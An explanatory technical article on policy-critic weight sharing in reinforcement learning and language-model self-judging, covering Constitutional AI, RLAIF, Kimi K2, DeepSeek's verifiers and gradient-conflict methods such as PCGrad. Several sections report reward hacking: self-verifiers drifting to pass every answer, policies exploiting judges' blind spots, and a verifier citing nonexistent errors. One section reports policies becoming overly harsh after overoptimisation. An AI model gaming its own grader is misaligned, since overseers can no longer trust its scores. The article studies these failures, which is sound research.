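# Interference when one network acts as both policy and its own critic

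## What does it mean for one network to be both policy and critic?

In reinforcement learning, a neural network produces an output, something rates it, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) so that highly rated outputs become more likely. The system needs a policy to produce the actions, which for a language model are the words of an answer, and a critic to score them. Engineers can build a separate network for each, but they often use one network for both because it takes less memory and computation. What the network learns in one role may help or hurt it in the other. Interference is a loss of performance in one role caused by training the same weights for the other. Researchers worried about it in game-playing agents some years before it became pressing again with language models that grade their own answers.

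### Kinds of critic

In reinforcement learning, "actor" usually means the policy and "critic" means a value function. Language-model training has added other scorers, so it is convenient to define a critic more broadly, as anything that scores the policy's output.

A value function predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation, such as a position in a game or a half-written answer. A reward model rates a finished answer with one number, and it learns from pairs of answers in which people, or another model, preferred one to the other. The two can have almost the same architecture, since each is typically a language model whose last layer produces a number instead of a word. But their training targets come from different sources, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The value function learns from the rewards that the current policy collects,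 rather than from a stored set of comparisons, so its targets shift whenever the policy changes.

A judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. With one well-known prompt, the model compares two answers, gives a short explanation and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie. A judge needs no special output layer or new training, though Lambert notes that judges have tended to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests of grading. A verifier is a judge with the narrower task of deciding whether an answer is correct. Some verifiers write "yes" or "no", and others return a probability.

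These critics do different amounts of harm when they are wrong. A value function estimates a reward that comes from somewhere else. When training uses that estimate only as a baseline to subtract, a poor estimate makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. A reward model, judge or verifier supplies the reward itself, so if it accepts wrong answers, training pushes the policy towards them.

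### How training moves the weights

A loss measures how far a network's output is from its target. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. When two losses depend on the same weights, their gradients add, and the resulting step can lower one loss while raising the other.

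Supervised fine-tuning trains the model, without a critic, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in example answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. DPO needs no separate reward model, but someone or something still has to choose the preferred answer in each pair.

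In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes answers and a reward model scores each one. PPO then uses a value function to estimate how much better or worse each token turned out than expected. This difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the token's probability. A clipping rule stops this adjustment once the probability has moved a set fraction from its starting value. PPO therefore has two losses, one for the policy and one for the value function.

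Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn 1, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them, as happens when a judge starts to pass every answer.

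### Four ways to house the two roles

In each arrangement, it matters which weights the policy and critic share and whether the critic changes during training. A critic whose weights stay fixed is called a frozen judge, while a live judge changes as the policy trains, either because it runs on the same weights or because it is updated separately.

The oldest of the four designs is one trunk with two output heads. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) discusses it for agents that play video games. The two roles share nearly all the layers, then one small head gives the probabilities of the possible moves and another predicts the value. The critic is live, because any update to the policy also changes the trunk under the value head. Language models can use this design too. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), one model of about 7 billion parameters writes,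 judges and edits formal planning problems. These roles share about 95% of the parameters, and each has its own small head. The judge is live, but a planning program provides an outside check. The judge gains a point for passing a problem that the program can solve and loses one for passing a problem that it can't.

A language model can play both roles without a second head, using one prompt that asks for an answer and another that asks for a grade. The roles then share every weight. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) use this setup in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model writes several answers to a prompt, grades each out of five against a list of criteria, and trains by DPO on the best and worst. The new model then answers and grades in the next round, so the judge changes during training, but only between rounds. The two roles are still different functions, because the prompt is part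 of the input. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), where the second role is forecasting rather than judging, points out that adding a forecasting instruction changes the probability the model gives even to its next action.

Other setups use copies of a network that start out identical and then diverge. Standard PPO for language models has several. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, count at least four models: the policy, a frozen reference copy of its starting point, a frozen reward model, and a value function that starts as a copy of the reward model and then trains. A judge can also be a copy. One of the comparison methods in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) trains a policy on yes-or-no verdicts from a frozen copy of the same base model. After the split, no gradient reaches both roles,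 so neither can overwrite the other. They very likely still share many of the same mistakes, because they started as the same network.

The last design keeps one large network fixed and gives each role its own adapter, usually LoRA, a small set of trainable weights that modifies the network's layers. Santacroce and colleagues give a single base model one adapter for the policy and another for the value function. With both switched off, the base model serves as the frozen reference and, through a second output head, as the frozen reward model. In a more recent example, the verifier in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) runs on the generator's frozen weights plus its own adapter and small head, which together are about 1% of the generator's size. An adapter-based critic can be live or frozen, and training the policy's adapter does not change it.

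### Why share at all

The most obvious reason to use one network for both roles is to save memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO with its four models would take about 220 gigabytes, against 71 for their single base with two adapters, even though the single base processed four examples at a time and full PPO only one. Much of that saving comes from training small adapters instead of whole networks. In game-playing agents, separate networks need roughly twice as many parameters as a shared one. When a model grades itself, there is also no need to run another large model throughout training, and the method works where no stronger judge exists, as Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft-SVeRL*.

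Sharing also lets the policy and critic reuse features, which are the internal representations a network builds of its input. A network that has learned to spot an approaching enemy in order to predict the score can use the same representation to decide when to jump. The benefit depends on the task. Cobbe and colleagues found sharing crucial in a set of games with raw images as input, but remark that it is often unnecessary when the input is simpler.

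The most ambitious reason to use one network for both roles is that the judge might improve along with the policy. A frozen reward model never improves during training, and Yuan and colleagues argue that this limits how good the policy can become. If the same model also does the grading, training might improve both skills. This hope is reasonable, but *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model's ability to check its own answers does not naturally grow with its size or its skill at producing answers.

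But sharing one network raises two worries. Cobbe and colleagues point out that joint training requires weighting the two losses against each other, and that even with a well-chosen weighting, progress on one objective may disturb the other. Dash and colleagues worry about the reward. When the verifier is fixed and separate from the policy, the policy can raise its reward only by writing answers that the verifier already scores highly. When both use the same parameters, training can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. In their unprotected run, accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that simple rules can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They attribute the drop to the verifier drifting towards "yes" for everything.

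### Three failures that look alike

A language model can solve school arithmetic problems and then, under a second prompt, mark its own solutions. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) records a wrong answer that a model gave during training and a strong judge accepted. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. If a model that marks its own solutions is disappointing at arithmetic when training ends, there are at least three explanations, and they call for different remedies.

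One problem is interference between gradients. Suppose an answer key supplies the reward for solutions, and the grading role trains on marks from human teachers. The model then can't gain reward by grading itself leniently, but the updates that improve its marking may still disturb the weights it uses for addition. To test for this, one can train an identical model on solutions alone, or give each role its own adapter, and check whether accuracy against the key is higher. A fall in accuracy under joint training is not enough by itself to show interference between gradients, because a badly designed reward can also cause it. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that answers got worse when a reward for answering was simply added to a reward for accurate self-scoring, because the model could collect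 reward by writing an obviously wrong answer and scoring it low. Separate weights alone would not fix that problem.

Judge drift is a change in how a live judge scores the same answers as training goes on. Researchers can detect it by setting aside a hundred solutions from before training, half of them right and half wrong, and having the model grade them at every checkpoint. If the model marks the answer 31 wrong in the first week and right in the third, its judging has changed. The average score is a poor guide because GRPO subtracts the group's average, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't affect training. The check should instead measure whether the model still ranks right answers above wrong ones.

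In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) ran this kind of test on a model that makes images and scores how well they match the prompt. They measured ranking by AUC, the chance that the judge puts a good example above a bad one, where 0.5 is guesswork. On a fixed set of examples, the AUC stayed at 0.812 for a frozen judge and fell to 0.630 for one that shared weights with the generator. They had blocked the reward's gradient from passing through the judge, so the judge changed only as a side effect of updates to the generator. Here interference caused the judge to drift. A judge can also drift without interference, as in self-rewarding training, which relies on the judge improving.

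The third explanation does not require the judge to change. A shared blind spot is a kind of wrong answer that the policy produces and several judges accept, and a policy can learn to produce more of it. In the arithmetic case, the model's solutions come to resemble the one about Quincy, with tidy working and an error in the last line. Its marks rise while its accuracy against the key stays flat. The fixed hundred solutions still get the same marks, but a frozen copy of the original judge passes more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones. If judges from other model families also pass more of them, the blind spot is not specific to one set of weights.

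Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found this pattern in a model that graded its own answers to grade-school maths problems and trained by DPO on the results. The share of answers it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, which the experiment kept low on purpose by suppressing step-by-step reasoning. The share of wrong answers accepted by a frozen copy of the original judge rose from 65% to 89%, and judges from two other families also accepted more of them. The policy and the judge shared all their weights during training, but the frozen copy did not change, so its higher acceptance rate shows that the answers themselves had become harder to reject.

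Chen and Pan also found that drift and exploitation can occur together in one run. Their image generator lost 9.4 points on GenEval, a benchmark of how faithfully images follow their prompts, when it trained against a judge that shared its weights, and 7.6 points when it trained against a frozen judge. Most of the loss on GenEval therefore occurred even without any change to the judge. As the policy moved away from the frozen judge, the correlation between the judge's scores and those of independent image raters fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

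## Which language-model training methods put both roles in one network?

People often use "judging itself" to describe quite different arrangements of a language model. The model may criticise its own draft while nothing is training. A frozen copy of the model may supply the reward while the original learns. Or one set of weights may both write the answers and score them while training changes those weights. Interference can occur only in the last arrangement, so classifying a method requires knowing which weights produce the score and which weights the next update changes. Fewer methods share weights during training than the phrase suggests, although some recent ones share more.

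### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a common example of a model that supposedly judges itself. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

The researchers started with an assistant already trained on human feedback to be helpful. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then asked the same model to point out what was harmful in its answer, then to rewrite the answer without the harm. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, picking a principle at random each time.

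Here one network plays both roles with the same weights, but those weights don't change during this stage, and the critique is text rather than a score. The model sometimes confused its roles, writing a revision when the prompt called for a critique, and the researchers fixed this by adding worked examples to the prompt. When they skipped the critiques and asked directly for a revision, large models produced answers that were about as harmless. The critiques from a 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated.

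In the next step, Bai and colleagues trained a different network from the one that wrote the critiques, though both came from the same series of pretrained models. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant, on the revised answers. They also mixed in ordinary helpful answers from the first assistant so that the new model would stay useful. This follows their detailed account of the training, whereas their abstract describes the step as fine-tuning the original model.

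Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate "feedback model" chose between them. The researchers showed the feedback model the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options A and B. They used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the label, so a label might be 70% to 30% instead of a single choice. In the main version, the feedback model was a pretrained language model. In a variant that reasoned step by step before choosing, it was the helpful assistant from the start of the process. The model that wrote the two answers did not choose between them in either version. Bai and colleagues describe this inconsistently, attributing the labels to "the language model itself" and, a paragraph later, to "an independent model".

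Finally, the researchers trained a reward model (they call it a preference model) on 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, and used it to train the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning. The reward model has its own weights, so updates to the policy cannot change them. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants significantly less harmful than assistants trained on human feedback alone. But with too much training, the policy became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues treat this as a case of optimising a score so far that it no longer measures what it should. Shared weights cannot explain these failures, because the policy and its critic had none at this stage.

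Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution, now a long prose document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and describes its own role in training as crucial. When Anthropic announced the document in January 2026, it said that Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses, which can help train future versions of Claude. On that description, an existing model's judgements help train a later model. Anthropic did not disclose whether the two models start from the same weights, whether the rankings train a separate reward model, or whether any Claude model ranks answers while its own weights are changing.

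### Copies that start out identical

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training in which a model supplies the preferences that people would otherwise give. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested how similar the judge and the policy could be. In its main experiments, Google's PaLM 2 Large compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned from its choices, and that reward model supplied the rewards for training a policy based on the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human raters preferred the policy's summaries to those of the supervised starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human preferences.

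When the researchers used Extra-Small as the judge too, the figure fell from 71% to 68%. The drop was not statistically significant, even though Extra-Small agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for Large and 50% for random guessing. So a weak judge can still improve a policy of its own size. But the judge and the policy had different weights. The judge had been trained to follow instructions in general, while the policy started from a version fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts.

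Lee and colleagues also tried a direct version of RLAIF that has no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If it puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the rating is 7.4, which the method then rescales to between −1 and 1. With Extra-Small as the judge, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time and to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, where the judge and the initial policy were the same checkpoint, the direct version beat the starting model 66% of the time.

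The policy and the judge had the same weights only until the first update, which changed the policy but not the judge. The value function also started as a copy, so one set of weights became three different networks. The experiment shows that training a model on judgements from a frozen copy of itself can improve it. It doesn't show whether the common origin helped or hurt, because Lee and colleagues did not run the dialogue task with an equally accurate judge from another model family.

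They suggest that the direct version did better partly because a reward model trained on the initial policy's answers becomes outdated as the policy's answers change. A prompted judge has no such training set, so it avoids this problem, but it can still have blind spots, as the frozen judge in Zhou's experiment did.

The names of these methods don't reliably indicate which networks are updated during training and which are frozen. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* presents its comparison method as an adaptation of self-rewarding training, but the method uses a frozen judge and is much closer to direct RLAIF.

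### Tying a live critic to checkable tasks

Some developers now let the critic change while the policy trains, especially for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer. According to Lambert, AI feedback has spread from preference labels to rubrics (written criteria for grading an answer), which extend reinforcement learning to such tasks.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Moonshot AI's self-critique rubric reward, in which one model both writes responses and judges them. Before reinforcement learning begins, Moonshot fine-tunes the model on preference data so that it starts as a competent judge. The "K2 actor" then writes several responses to a prompt, and the "K2 critic" ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics express the basic values Moonshot wants in an assistant, others are meant to stop the policy from gaming the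 reward, and human annotators write more for particular kinds of instruction. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, the critic can to some extent weigh it against its own preferences.

A critic that ranks responses can't accept all of them, whereas the pass-or-fail verifier in the unprotected run by Dash and colleagues came to accept everything. K2's training objective also subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does, which cancels out any general leniency. The critic could still come to prefer the wrong responses.

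To prevent this, Moonshot continuously trains the critic on the policy's attempts at problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, where an answer key or a set of tests determines success. The company reasons that a critic that keeps learning from objective results will also judge better on tasks without them, and that its standards will keep pace with the policy.

That transfer is the method's weak point, because getting better at spotting faulty programs may not make a model better at judging essays. Moonshot's account of the reward includes no test of the critic on subjective tasks with and without the updates. K2 does not depend on self-judgement alone. Moonshot also trained a dedicated judge for factual accuracy, which looks for sentences making claims that the given text doesn't support.

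Moonshot does not specify whether the K2 actor and critic share weights during reinforcement learning. Its announcement on the Kimi website states that the model acts as its own critic, while the technical report refers to a "critic model" that receives updates of its own. The report's description would fit either one network with two prompts or two copies that started out the same. The critic is updated during training in either case, but the two roles could interfere only if they share a network.

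### Taking turns

DeepSeek has published a fuller account of how its policy and critic exchange weights. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Every step of a proof has to hold, so the training needed a critic that could read the reasoning, not just check the final answer.

Training started with the verifier. Mathematicians gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound with minor errors, or 0 if it was fatally flawed. The verifier learned to write an analysis of the proof and predict the score. Its reward was one minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians' score, so predicting 0.5 for a fatally flawed proof earned a reward of 0.5.

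This left a loophole, since a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues trained a second critic, a meta-verifier, to grade the analyses and multiplied its grade into the verifier's reward. The analyses' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement in the analyses is less certain than these grades suggest, because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement.

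The proof generator then starts as a copy of the trained verifier. The verifier scores the generator's proofs but isn't trained further in that round, so training the generator can't make the verifier more lenient.

When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Since generators in this system begin as verifiers, training on proof-writing may have damaged their judging. The difference in task could also explain this, because the verifier receives a finished proof and a prompt devoted to checking it, while the generator has to assess a proof it has just written. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

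Their remedy was to reward the generator for both jobs. For a response in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is high when the generator's own mark is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the analysis that accompanies it. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator gives it 0 and describes the flaws accurately, and 0 if the generator gives it full marks. The generator therefore earns more by admitting that a proof failed, but it has no incentive to fail on purpose, because any proof that the verifier scores as perfect earns at least 0.76. Training in this phase changes the same weights for writing and for judging, so interference is possible. However, the generator's own mark never determines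 the proof score, so overrating a proof does not increase the reward.

After each round, the researchers combine both skills in one checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on samples that passed a filter. The next round's verifier starts from that checkpoint. The final generator both writes and checks proofs. In the hardest tests, it checked each of its proofs with 64 separate analyses and revised the best ones. Mathematicians judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 points out of 120.

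One set of weights can evidently become very good at both roles. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a generator and verifier that stayed separate throughout, so it is unclear whether combining them made performance worse in either role.

In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the expert labels on new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If enough analyses with confirmed flaws agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws, the proof received full marks. The researchers found that these labels agreed well with the experts' judgements. Even so, a proof with a flaw that every analysis missed would enter the training data labelled as correct, so a shared blind spot could pass from one round to the next.

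### One network trained for both at once

DeepSeek went further with its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer trains a conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy network evaluates the responses using rubrics, and DeepSeek calls it a generative reward model in this role. Unlike Constitutional AI or direct RLAIF, this method uses reinforcement learning to train one network both to answer and to judge.

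DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability carries over into its evaluations and makes the scores highly robust, so a small, varied set of human annotations is enough. It calls the resulting performance superior but gives no comparison with a frozen or separate judge. It also leaves out details that bear on interference, including how it balances the two objectives, exactly how it rewards a good judgement, and whether the scores come from the newest weights or a slightly older copy.

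The joint training also happens in only one stage. DeepSeek first trains specialist models for different fields, and it describes the self-judging as part of this stage. It then trains a final model to imitate more than ten specialists. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities at each token closer to those of the relevant specialist. This second stage needs no judge because the specialists' probabilities are the target.

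DeepSeek says that reinforcement learning on all the fields together often degrades performance, so it chose imitation instead. It trains fields such as mathematics and coding in separate weights to keep them from harming each other, yet it trains answering and judging in the same weights. Those two roles may conflict less, but DeepSeek's account of the method includes no measurements of that.

In the comparison below, an outside source of truth is anything that corrects the critic and does not come from the models themselves.

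| Method | What the two roles share | Judge while the policy trains | Outside source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, critique and revision, by Bai and colleagues | All weights | No training at this stage | Written principles only |
| Constitutional AI, reinforcement learning, by Bai and colleagues | No weights | Frozen reward model | Human comparisons for helpfulness; written principles for harm |
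| Direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue, by Lee and colleagues | The starting checkpoint | Frozen | None during training |
| Self-critique reward in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Not disclosed for reinforcement learning | Live | Checkable tasks; human-written rubrics |
| Proof generator and verifier, by Shao and colleagues | Starting weights, combined again after each round | Frozen within a round, retrained between rounds | Expert scores, with automatic labels for new proofs in the last two rounds |
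| Generative reward model in *DeepSeek-V4* | All weights, in the specialist stage | Live | A small set of human annotations; rubrics |
| Current Claude training, with the constitution by Askell and colleagues | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The written constitution; other checks on the rankings not disclosed |

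## How can training one role damage the other?

DeepSeek trains the same weights to answer and to judge. Whether this does harm depends on how a training step affects both the answering loss and the judging loss. That effect can be calculated the same way for any policy and critic that share weights, whether the critic is a value function with its own output head or a judge that differs from the policy only in its prompt.

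### The effect of one training step

Let g_P be the gradient of the policy's loss and g_C the gradient of the critic's loss, both taken over the shared weights. Each is a list with one number per weight. Training on the sum of the two losses with step size s changes the weights by −s(g_P + g_C). For a small step, a loss changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient and the change in the weights: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This gives

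change in critic's loss ≈ −s(g_C·g_P + |g_C|²)

where |g_C| is the length of the critic's gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The |g_C|² term comes from the critic's own training and always lowers its loss. The g_C·g_P term comes from the policy's training. If it is positive, the policy's updates help the critic, which is positive transfer. If it is negative, they work against it.

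Researchers usually report the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed. A negative value is called gradient conflict. The critic still improves under a mild conflict, but more slowly. Its loss rises only when g_C·g_P is below −|g_C|², because the policy's gradient then raises that loss more than the critic's own gradient lowers it.

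A network with two weights might have a policy-loss gradient g_P = (8, 0) and a critic-loss gradient g_C = (−1, 2), with step size s = 0.01. Lowering the first weight reduces the policy's loss but raises the critic's. Lowering the second weight reduces the critic's loss and leaves the policy's unchanged, so the gradients conflict only on the first weight. Their dot product is −8 and their lengths are 8 and about 2.24, which gives a cosine of about −0.45. To first order, one gradient step on the summed loss changes the policy's loss by −0.01 × (64 − 8), a fall of 0.56, and the critic's by −0.01 × (5 − 8), a rise of 0.03.

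Halving the policy's gradient to (4, 0) leaves the cosine at −0.45, but the critic's loss now falls by 0.01. In a small step, the critic's loss rises only if the cosine is below −|g_C|/|g_P|, and halving the policy's gradient moves that threshold from −0.28 to −0.56. The role with the longer gradient therefore can't have its loss rise in a small step, so the two losses can't both rise at once. A study needs to report gradient lengths as well as cosines to show whether the policy's gradient is only slowing the critic's learning or is raising its loss.

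Conflict at one step can also be temporary. Suppose the two losses are (x + 2y)² and (x − y)². Both are zero at x = y = 0, so one setting of the weights is perfect for both roles. Yet at x = 2, y = 1 the gradients are (8, 16) and (2, −2), and their dot product is −16, so the roles conflict at that point. Lasting interference requires another cause, such as too little capacity for both roles, or a training run that stalls or stops before reaching the shared solution.

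### Side effects on a judge that is not training

Many self-judging methods leave the judge's accuracy out of the update altogether. The judge gives an answer a score, and the training procedure treats that score as a fixed number, as if an outside marker had supplied it. To see what this accomplishes, write J(y) for the judge's score of answer y and π(y) for the probability that the policy writes y. When both depend on the same weights, the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

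gradient of average reward = average of [J(y) × gradient of log π(y)] + average of [gradient of J(y)]

When one network both writes and scores the answers, the gradient of the expected score has two parts. The first makes highly scored answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers the policy already gives, which trains the critic to be lenient. Treating the score as a constant removes the second part, so the update no longer directly trains the critic to be lenient.

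The first part still changes the shared weights that the judge uses, though. Suppose researchers keep a fixed set of answers with known grades but don't train on it, and let g_C be the gradient of the judge's error on that set. A policy update then changes the judge's error by about −s(g_C·g_P). The |g_C|² term, which would offset a small conflict between the gradients, is missing because nothing is training the judge to stay accurate. Any negative cosine therefore makes the judge worse. In the two-weight example, the policy's update alone raises the critic's loss by 0.08, compared with 0.03 when the critic also trains.

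The judge drift that Chen and Pan found in their image generator was a side effect of this kind. But since the update isn't aimed at the judge, it could just as easily make the judge better. Language models show side effects in both directions. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one subject at a time and tested it on the others. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, its science accuracy rose from 34.9% to 42.5%. After supervised fine-tuning on science alone, its accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31% to 10%.

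Updates from similar prompts tend to push the weights in similar directions, so small unintended changes to the judge may accumulate instead of mostly canceling out, as random changes would. The altered judge then scores the next batch of answers, creating a feedback loop in which a side effect of one step becomes part of the reward in the next.

### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

If opposing gradients are the problem, an obvious remedy is to edit them before taking the step. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced the best-known method, PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It leaves the gradients alone when their cosine is zero or positive. When the cosine is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

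new g_P = g_P − (g_P·g_C / |g_C|²) g_C

and likewise for g_C with the roles swapped. In the example, the policy's gradient changes from (8, 0) to (6.4, 3.2), and the critic's from (−1, 2) to (0, 2). Each is now at right angles to the other's original. Their sum is (6.4, 5.2), and with the same step size both losses fall.

| Update in the two-weight example | Change in policy's loss | Change in critic's loss |
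|---|---|---|
| Critic's gradient only | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Policy's gradient only | −0.64 | +0.08 |
| Sum of the two | −0.56 | +0.03 |
| Sum with the critic's loss counted twice | −0.48 | −0.02 |
| PCGrad | −0.512 | −0.04 |

PCGrad lowers the combined loss more than the plain sum does (0.552 versus 0.53) only because its step is about 13% longer. For steps of equal length, no direction lowers the combined loss faster than the plain sum. PCGrad changes how the improvement is divided between the roles.

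Yu and colleagues proposed that conflict between gradients does serious damage when two other conditions hold at the same time, a combination they called the "tragic triad". One condition is that the gradients differ greatly in length, so the longer one dominates the step. The other is high curvature, where the slope of the loss changes quickly as the weights move. They did not claim that conflict is harmful on its own.

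The first-order formula assumes a constant slope, so it leaves out the effect of curvature. Suppose the critic's loss has a curvature of 20 in every direction. This adds ½ × 20 × s² times the squared length of the summed gradient, or 0.053, so the critic's loss rises by 0.083 instead of 0.03. Under PCGrad, the extra term is 0.068, so the predicted fall of 0.04 becomes a rise of 0.028. PCGrad still reduces the damage here, but it fully protects the critic only when steps are small enough for the first-order estimate to hold.

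Yu and colleagues proved that, for two losses, one PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than one ordinary step if the gradients conflict strongly enough given their difference in length, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. They also proved that, for convex (bowl-shaped) losses and small steps, PCGrad ends up either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point the projection removes both gradients entirely, so training stops even if one gradient is a hundred times longer than the other. They consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from small random batches are noisy and will rarely be exactly opposed.

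PCGrad's most striking results came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. One network trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% in a set of fifty, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half of either set. The underlying algorithm had a policy and a value function, but PCGrad removed only conflicts between tasks. It compared the policy's gradient for one task with the policy's gradient for another, and did the same for the value function. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about interference between a policy and its critic.

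### Gradient surgery or a well-chosen weighting?

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods like PCGrad with simply minimising the summed losses, on three image datasets and the Meta-World robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues combined the summed loss with standard techniques from single-task training. For the image datasets, they used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and a penalty on large weights. For the robot tasks, they used a larger store of past experience, a penalty on the policy's weights and better scaling of the rewards.

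None of the specialised methods did consistently better than the plain sum of the task losses. On the fifty robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly, and a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every task, so it was also about 35 times slower on a dataset with 40 labels per face. Kurin and colleagues think the earlier Meta-World comparison made joint training look bad partly because it didn't normalise the rewards.

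They also showed algebraically that PCGrad is itself a kind of weighting. It multiplies each gradient by a factor, with the larger factor going to the shorter gradient. In the two-weight example, its update equals 1.125 × g_P + 2.6 × g_C. Counting the critic's loss about 2.3 times as heavily as the policy's would have moved the weights in the same direction. PCGrad's remaining advantage is that it recalculates the factors at every step, so it adapts as the gradients change.

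Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether this adaptation helps. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, which they chose because the two languages differ so much that interference seemed likely. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to trace a curve of the best trade-offs that fixed weights could reach. The results of PCGrad and the other specialised methods all fell on that curve, and the weights these methods assigned to the two languages barely changed in most runs. When the researchers replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far less data, only fixed weights achieved the best results on new text, at roughly a 30/70 split.

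Xin and colleagues suspect that many reported gains come from poorly tuned baselines. In their experiments, searching only a coarse grid of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so repeated runs with different seeds would not expose an unfair comparison. Calculating separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. The extra computation was better used on a deeper model, since one four times as deep ran at about the same speed with the plain method and was better at both languages.

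The main reply, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), is a theoretical study of linear networks in which one shared layer feeds a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own optimum at once, whatever the weighting of the task losses. If it has fewer, the tasks compete, and no weighting can reach some of the balanced compromises in certain cases. The paper illustrates this with three tasks and a single shared unit. In its experiments on a real dataset, specialised methods also found balanced solutions that weighted sums did not reach.

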